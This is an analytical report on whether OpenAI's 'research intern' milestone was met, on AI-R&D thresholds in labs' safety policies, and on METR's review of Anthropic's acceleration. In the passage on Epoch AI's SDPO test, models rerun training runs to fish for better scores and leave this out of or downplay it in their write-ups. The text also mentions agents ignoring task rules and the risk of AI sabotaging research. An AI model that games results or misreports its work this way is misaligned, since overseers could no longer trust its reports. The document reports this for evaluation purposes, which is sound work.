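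Powerful AI is probably at the approver level if it asks for clarification only when it is stuck, and at the consultant level if it also asks what people would prefer. None of the five definitions requires the observer level. OpenAI's wording for 2028 seems to rule that level out, because a supervisor who can only switch the system off provides little supervision.

Even a confident placement at one level would hide how much an AI's independence varies from task to task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI worked on each part of the model's development, from L1 to L5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached L4, meaning that AI planned, carried out and repeated the work within limits that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms reached only L2.

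The filter project would probably be just as uneven, with people barely involved in the "run" phase but heavily involved in "decide". A company could show this by reporting, for each of Epoch AI's six phases, the most independent level at which its AI reliably succeeds and the level at which the company lets it work.

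## Whether OpenAI's research intern arrived on time

OpenAI announced its research intern by the deadline, so critics questioned its definition of the intern rather than the date. The company relied on its own measurements, but it did not say which one it used to decide that it had met the goal or what result would have counted as missing it.

### How much OpenAI's staff use agents

Most of the figures that OpenAI published describe how much its research staff use agents, and only a few describe how well the agents do:

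| Measure | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August |
| Median researcher's use | More than $600 a day |
| 90th-percentile researcher's use | More than $7,000 a day |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025 |
| Success rates, January to July | Generally rising across several task lengths |
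| Help on tasks of 4–8 human hours | At least one intervention in over half of the successes |
| High-level planning | A "minimal fraction" of agents' output |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran 24.8 hours (3.1 × 8) for every eight hours a person worked. A researcher could reach that figure by leaving four agents running for a little over six hours each.

Kahn described this as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked, but eWeek pointed out that OpenAI had measured the agents' use rather than their output. Three agents that spend a day failing to fix the same bug add three agent-workdays to the total without producing any research. Agents' running time was still below human working time before June. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a person's work, OpenAI's total research output per employee would have at least doubled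 over the summer, which OpenAI did not claim.

The average also hides large differences between people. If nine out of ten researchers each used one agent-workday a day and the tenth used 22, the average would be 3.1, although nobody would use close to that amount. OpenAI's spending figures suggest a milder version of this pattern, since researchers at the 90th percentile use more than ten times as much as the median researcher.

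Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. This is some evidence that the agents are useful, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to train models or serve customers, but it is weak evidence about research in particular. Willison (2026), a software developer who commented on the post the day it appeared, thought OpenAI's experience in 2026 was like that of "pretty much everyone else" who writes software.

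OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median researcher might be an engineer who keeps training clusters working. That engineer's increased use of coding agents would show little about whether an AI can carry out research tasks.

The record number of experiments is similarly hard to interpret. Experiments increased along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI had also gained a lot of computing power since 2025. With twice as many chips, researchers could run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from agents. The count also gives careless and decisive experiments the same weight.

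Some of the better evidence comes from OpenAI's internal technical support. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Several teams saw lower attendance at their office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them, though Kahn wrote that several had stopped. Researchers would have had little reason to ask their colleagues less often unless the agents' answers were good enough. Still, most people would expect a research intern to do much more than fix broken experiments.

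OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which understates the importance of planning, because a decision to abandon a project might take ten words when the project's code took ten thousand. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set its research priorities, so the agents probably do little of the planning.

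### How often the agents succeed

To estimate success rates, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions by whether the task had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by its estimates of how long a person would have needed, whereas METR times people doing its tasks. OpenAI then dropped every session whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did, can change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier counts 40 successes, 20 failures and 40 uncertain cases. Without the uncertain cases, the success rate is 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The uncertain cases are probably also the most like research. It is easy to tell whether a script ran, but a researcher who asks an agent why a model has become worse at reading long documents might not know for weeks whether the answer was right.

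Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and if they choose only those they expect the agents to manage, the success rate is higher than it would be on all of the researchers' work. As researchers come to trust the agents, they will start giving them harder tasks, which can hide progress.

A bigger problem is that "a few days" means roughly 16 to 32 working hours, but OpenAI's text gives a success rate only for tasks of four to eight hours, at most one working day. Its charts show success rates by task length, but they omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. They may therefore leave out the longest tasks, which are probably the rarest.

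Even the figure for four to eight hours does not measure how often agents succeed. Over half of the successes would involve an intervention if agents completed 60 out of 100 such tasks and needed help with 33 of the 60, or if they completed only ten and needed help with six. An intervention could also be anything from a one-line reminder to an hour spent rewriting the agent's code.

OpenAI published more useful figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any human intervention:

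| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the share of longer tasks that agents completed without help rose steadily, it was about 32% in September, when OpenAI declared success. In October, doubling the length of a task reduced the share completed by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. If this pattern continued, agents would complete about 27% of 8–16 hour tasks and 20% of 16–32 hour tasks without help. This extrapolates from two points, but it gives a rough idea of how an intern might do on tasks of "a few days".

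The rates also varied by type of work. OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specified that the 46% refers to "delegated" tasks, so it excludes research tasks of the same length that people at OpenAI kept for themselves.

### The case for OpenAI

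OpenAI's definition explicitly allows for human direction, so the interventions do not contradict its claim. Gear Live, though otherwise critical, granted that the comparison to an intern holds up well because human interns need correction too. A student who finished a third of day-long tasks alone, and many of the others after talking with a supervisor, might be quite a good intern.

The figures may also understate what OpenAI had by its deadline. The September success rates stop in July, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only days before the announcement. The unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled between March and October, so a few months make a big difference.

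OpenAI can also point to its July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna. OpenAI said this had saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. According to The Decoder, Sol worked from a "fairly underspecified prompt", which would go beyond the intern's well-defined tasks. But one success that OpenAI chose to publicize does not show how often its agents succeed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not mention Sol's contribution in the 81-page document it published about the model's abilities and risks.

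OpenAI's own staff also have the impression that agents are speeding up their research. They know the work better than anyone outside, and many can compare it with how they worked a year earlier. However, they work for the company that set the goal, and it is hard for anyone to judge how long a project would have taken without the agents.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes much the same division of labor across AI companies. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI also proposes and tests its own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the AI's role can reasonably be described as an intern's.

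### A goal that was hard to miss

But without a required success rate or a limit on human help, almost any capable agent would have met the definition.

Suppose an agent has just a 5% chance of completing a three-day task. If OpenAI's researchers try 100 such tasks, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

or over 99%. An organization full of people who use agents every day would make 100 attempts quickly. OpenAI could then truthfully claim to have met its definition with a system that fails at 95% of these tasks, although its agents are almost certainly much better than this.

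Gear Live proposed ignoring the definition and watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. This would measure results, but it would not isolate the agents' contribution, because OpenAI's computing power is growing too. Safety measures can also slow releases even when the agents are excellent, if OpenAI doesn't trust them. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models for two weeks that summer while it secured its systems.

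A fairer test would give researchers the same work with and without the intern. In a similar experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

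This was a pilot with one task, and it compared a newer AI with an older one instead of with no AI. But random assignment deals with the problem that enthusiastic users may be better researchers. OpenAI could run the same experiment on its own staff with a task that takes several days, and publish how much human time each group needed.

### Can AI do assigned research work?

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot test its internal setup, but several groups gave similar models research work in 2026. Their results seem to conflict because the groups differed in how much of the work a person had done before the AI started.

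Epoch AI ran the outside test closest to an intern's ordinary duties. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that the group's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job earlier, AI failed every task.

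A score of 65% means that the AI met about two-thirds of the marking criteria, not that two-thirds of the work was ready to use. A chart with the right data and a wrong label might score 90% and still need a person to fix it. A 65% score fits a useful intern who works under direction much better than one whose work nobody has to check.

The company Prime Intellect tested how long agents could work on their own. It ran 153 attempts with 18 models on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with eight powerful chips per attempt and no human involvement. Some attempts lasted up to eight days. The task suits an agent because every change produces a score that shows whether it helped. Prime Intellect doubted that methods found this way would necessarily work for training large models, but the exercise could count as an intern's task even if they didn't.

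The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is mainly about open-ended research, but part of it is relevant to the intern. They gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate credits for running experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug that the agents could not, but otherwise did none of the engineering. Before seeing the results, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

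Six days of engineering with so little help is good evidence that an agent can carry out "a few days" of well-defined work. However, the agents also ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. A supervisor who checked the papers would have caught this in a minute.

### Can AI do open-ended research?

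The agents did much worse on the research itself. Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' paper on the "personas" that language models adopt received a 2, and their paper on detecting when data in tables has changed received a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents began well, with ideas similar to the original authors'. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

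The agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess their drafts, but its feedback did not help much. The reviewer rejected the drafts in every round of revision and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again with a better experiment, although both finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

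A test on two papers cannot give a reliable failure rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To check whether their setup was at fault, they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. Sol used a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

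This result is evidence against a full automated AI researcher, especially since the agents did not have to choose the question. It is much weaker evidence against the intern. A researcher who checked in on the second day would probably have noticed that the datasets were too small and sent the agent back to work, which "under human direction" allows.

Epoch AI ran a test with a more objective score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to do everything from coming up with the idea to analyzing the results.

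On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 found no method that helped, but it may have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI R&D, as Kirgis and colleagues noted.

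Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. If a useless method beats the old one by luck in 10% of runs, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

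Such dishonesty matters for the intern as well as the researcher, because a supervisor who can't trust an agent's report has to check the underlying runs. Kirgis and colleagues found none in their experiment, where the agents dropped attractive claims that their evidence didn't support. Even so, a company that reports success rates should explain how it would detect dishonest reports.

Epoch AI's follow-up tests come closer to an intern's job. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, and in another test Fable 5 received the full text. Implementing a published method is a fairly well-defined task, yet none of the models matched the original result. Astra did best, with a partial version of SDPO that it did not credit, while Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after a few disappointing experiments. This is one difficult task, but it shows that agents can struggle with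 an intern's work as well as with coming up with new ideas.

In Fujimura's experiment, where the agent also chose the question, AI reviewers gave the five papers low ratings for novelty and general importance. They judged the papers to be at or near the standard for a workshop, but below that for a main conference. Fujimura had not checked whether these reviewers agree with human reviewers, so the ratings are only suggestive.

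### Better than experts at choosing experiments

The most impressive outside result is for a skill between the intern's and the full researcher's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on problems set by someone else. The models described each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran the code and reported back. Human experts used the same coding agent, so they competed with the models on judgment, not programming.

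The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant research beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models' results were judged against the best expert result. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

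The main measure was how much computing time a model needed to reach the same score as the expert:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{expert's GPU time}}{\text{model's GPU time}}$$

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably better than the experts, but how much better is quite uncertain. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

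The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate had not sped up. An AI that reaches an expert's result in half the time does not necessarily find a much better one later.

This seems hard to reconcile with the poor judgment that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Opus 5.5 is newer than the Opus 4.8 they used, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks were also very different. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a numerical score, so the score soon showed when an idea had failed. The agents writing conference papers had to decide what would count as a good answer.

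TasteVal suggests that, on problems with a clear score, an AI can design the experiments itself as well as carry out a researcher's instructions. This supports a generous reading of what an intern can do. It does not show that a full researcher has arrived, because the models did not choose the problems or decide how to measure success.

### Did OpenAI meet its goal?

The answer depends on what "research intern" means:

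| Reading of the milestone | Verdict for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents can complete some well-defined tasks of a few days, with any amount of human direction | Met |
| Agents complete most such tasks without human help | Not met |
| Agents complete most such tasks with only light direction | Undecidable on public evidence |
| Agents meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers | Undecidable on public evidence, but probably met |

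OpenAI's agents could very likely complete some tasks of this kind, which is all the published definition requires. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed days of engineering work almost unaided, and METR found in November that GPT-6 Astra could finish checkable tasks that take people about a working week.

If "automated" means usually able to work alone, OpenAI's research intern did not arrive on time. In October, a month after the deadline, agents at OpenAI completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. They are very unlikely to have done better on tasks two to four times as long.

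The reading that allows light direction is closest to what Pachocki described in his April interview, where he used the phrase "mostly autonomously". OpenAI found that over half of its successful 4–8 hour tasks involved "1 or more" interventions, but this does not show how much direction people gave. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the overall success rate for tasks of 16 to 32 hours and how much time people spent helping.

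Meaningful acceleration was part of OpenAI's original goal in October 2025, and it is the interpretation of the goal that matters most for AI progress. The staff's impressions, the drop in help-desk activity and METR's pilot all suggest that agents are speeding up research. But OpenAI has not published a comparison of similar research projects with and without agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether its researchers are working 10% faster or twice as fast.

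## Safety-policy thresholds and METR's check on Anthropic

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe automated research in their safety policies as well as in their public forecasts and interviews. The policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or reporting. A company has reason to announce early that it has built a research intern, because the news impresses customers and investors, but much less reason to do so when it crosses a safety threshold, because it then has to pay for safeguards and might have to delay a model.

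Anthropic's thresholds in the table below come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and either company may have revised its wording since.

| Threshold | What AI has to do | Pass mark | Who decides |
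|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Compared with the same researchers in 2024; no number | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automate AI R&D, either as a superhuman research scientist or by speeding up progress | For speed: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same |
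| Anthropic, substitution | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers | At no more than about five times the cost | Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Plausibly cause much faster AI progress | Twice the earlier rate | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI development | "Substantially" faster than in the past; no number | Internal governance bodies |
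| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI | At roughly the same total cost | The same |

OpenAI's thresholds are stricter than its milestones. An AI that needs correcting every hour can meet the definition of a research intern, but it would be less help than a good mid-career engineer. The "Critical" threshold is close to what Pachocki called a "fully automated AI researcher" in the 2025 livestream, but it also specifies how much faster AI development must become. If a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, it would have to take four.

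OpenAI could set a pass mark for its March 2028 milestone by stating whether the automated AI researcher has to reach the "Critical" level. It might be reluctant, because its 2025 policy committed it to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's automation threshold takes cost into account, unlike Hassabis's definition of AGI. An AI that did a team's work at 100 times the team's cost would not cross the threshold. The acceleration threshold is less precise, since one reader could take "substantially" to mean 30% faster and another 300%.

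Anthropic's thresholds are more exact than its forecast of powerful AI, but less demanding, because they concern only AI R&D.

### Anthropic's two conditions

The substitution condition depends on what AI could do, so AI could meet it without Anthropic dismissing anyone. If the company's researchers and engineers cost $1 billion a year, AI would have to be able to do all their work for no more than about $5 billion a year.

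Anthropic's other condition, "dramatic acceleration", has two parts. First, the company has to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate. The earlier rate is either the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it saw without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training uses three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double the rate is therefore worth a $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold increase.

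Second, it has to be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI automating research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. The trend also has to look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic presumably required only plausibility because proving the cause could take longer than the acceleration itself.

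Only Anthropic can determine that the threshold has been met. In practice, the decision falls to Amodei and the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, who approve the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that it redacts heavily. It has also promised that, if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It recommends a longer list of safeguards for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them if other companies do not.

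### From an entry-level researcher to a doubling

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. This level resembled OpenAI's research intern milestone but was much stricter because it required full automation. OpenAI's agents in October 2026, which completed about a third of day-long tasks without help, would not have met it.

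Anthropic dropped the entry-level test when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, probably because the test was a poor measure of the danger the company was worried about. In a May 2025 revision, Anthropic had explained that its main worry at this level was AI sabotaging its work from inside. The current policy covers sabotage under a separate threshold, for AI that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive systems. Such an AI could do great damage without being able to replace a junior researcher. The change makes sense for safety, but it removed the published standard that would have been most useful for judging a research intern.

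The February version described the remaining level in terms of compressing two years of progress into one. Readers found this unclear. In April, Anthropic published a clearer definition, which it said did not significantly change the substance.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the rate of progress, but help from AI restored it. AI would have doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, yet progress would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic excluded such cases because whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The company wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

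The July answer is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to cross. It took effect one week before 15 July, the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its next risk report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning about this threshold in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It said its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

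In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement.

A private version of the report, which METR read, was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

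"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but readers of the public version could not have known that the margin was 0.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

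METR published that review on 5 November along with a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how much employees used AI.

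Anthropic also shared scores for models it had not released, and the dates when most employees first had access to them. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, which METR used mostly to analyze data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

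METR worked under better terms at Anthropic than in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. At Anthropic, METR had sole control of its conclusions and could disclose when a redaction affected them. But Anthropic alone decided which of its non-public information to redact.

### Turning test scores into a rate of progress

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into a single score, even though different models have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

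$$\text{expected result}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steeply results rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. If a benchmark has $a=0.2$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%, one 5 points above it gets 73%, and one 10 points above it gets 88%. Saturated tests are a problem because models 25 and 30 points above the difficulty on the same benchmark get 99.3% and 99.8%, and a few badly worded questions could hide the difference.

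The rate of progress is the slope of a line through the best models' scores over time. In an invented example, a company's best model scores 100 in March 2024, 119 in October 2025 and 142 in October 2026. The top score rose 19 points in the first 19 months, or one point a month, and 23 points in the next 12 months, or about 1.9 a month. Progress therefore became about 1.9 times as fast. At the old rate, the last year's gain would have taken 23 months.

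Small changes in the inputs move this ratio a lot. If the newest model's true score is 138, the ratio falls to about 1.6. It falls to about 1.5 if the company gained 15 points in one especially good year before October 2025 and uses that year as the baseline.

METR's actual estimates varied in a similar way:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
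| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest new tasks are only slightly harder than older ones, a model that solves them has improved less than the main estimate implies. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval.

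METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A lasting acceleration is also hard to distinguish from one unusually good model. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted a trend line to its models' scores, which rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, putting it about five months ahead of the trend, but the next model, Opus 4.7, was almost back on it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that people who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump. The newer unreleased models make this much less likely, and including them raised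 the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The overall judgment of "about twice" compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies to well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed with it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, described development as moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which leaves out most of the baseline period. They also noted that Amodei called on the industry to slow down while METR was still doing its research.

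### How much of it was AI?

An index can show that progress has sped up but not why. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of it in three. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Companies could have developed these models without any help from AI.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share.

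If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the acceleration is the extra 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This calculation does not account for how causes can reinforce each other. For example, new employees are more useful if they have good AI agents.

The interviews support more than one cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

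Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reported that the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

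This motive is reasonable, and even people worried about RSI might share it, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every laboratory do so. But the redactions leave the public with a benchmark trend that could be as low as 1.1 and METR's word that the rest of the evidence points to about two. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also warned that the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so full publication might not have settled the matter.

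METR's judgment still deserves considerable trust. Its researchers had no stake in finding an acceleration, and according to Mowshowitz they had not expected a substantial one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The main reason for caution is that METR depends on AI companies for access and has acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticizing redactions.

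### "May imminently meet" or already met?

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, and had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

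McCandlish replied to METR's assessment in a post on X, the Associated Press reported. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. In these remarks he neither accepted nor rejected Cotra's reading, although he is one of the two people whose decision counts.

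Both sides are working from the same number, two. They can still disagree because the threshold leaves several things open:

| Question | Reading on which the threshold is met | Reading on which it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Is 1.9 a doubling? | Yes, within the margin of error | No, it is below 2 |
| What is the baseline? | The average from March 2024 to October 2025 | The fastest sustained stretch, which may be higher |
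| Whose progress counts? | Anthropic's (1.9 times) | All developers' (1.4 times) |
| Does the doubling have to have happened? | No, Anthropic need only "expect" it | Yes, Anthropic should wait until it can measure it |
| Did AI cause it? | Plausibly, at about 80% | Unclear, since staff disagree |

The gap between 1.9 and 2 is the least important of these. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure is roughly as likely to be above 2 as below it. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell 1.9 from 2, although the gap looks larger when converted into computing power. In Anthropic's example, a year at 1.9 times the normal rate is worth a 65-fold increase ($9^{1.9}$), and a year at twice the normal rate is worth an 81-fold increase.

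The baseline is a better reason to doubt Cotra's reading. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR's figure compares the last year with the whole period since March 2024. METR warned that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If the company's best three consecutive generations improved 20% faster than the average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

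The policy also refers to the pace of "AI progress" without specifying whose. Anthropic's own rate seems the natural choice, because Anthropic can observe its own models best and is trying to detect the automation of its own research. But if Anthropic is only catching up after a slow period, the rate for all developers is more informative.

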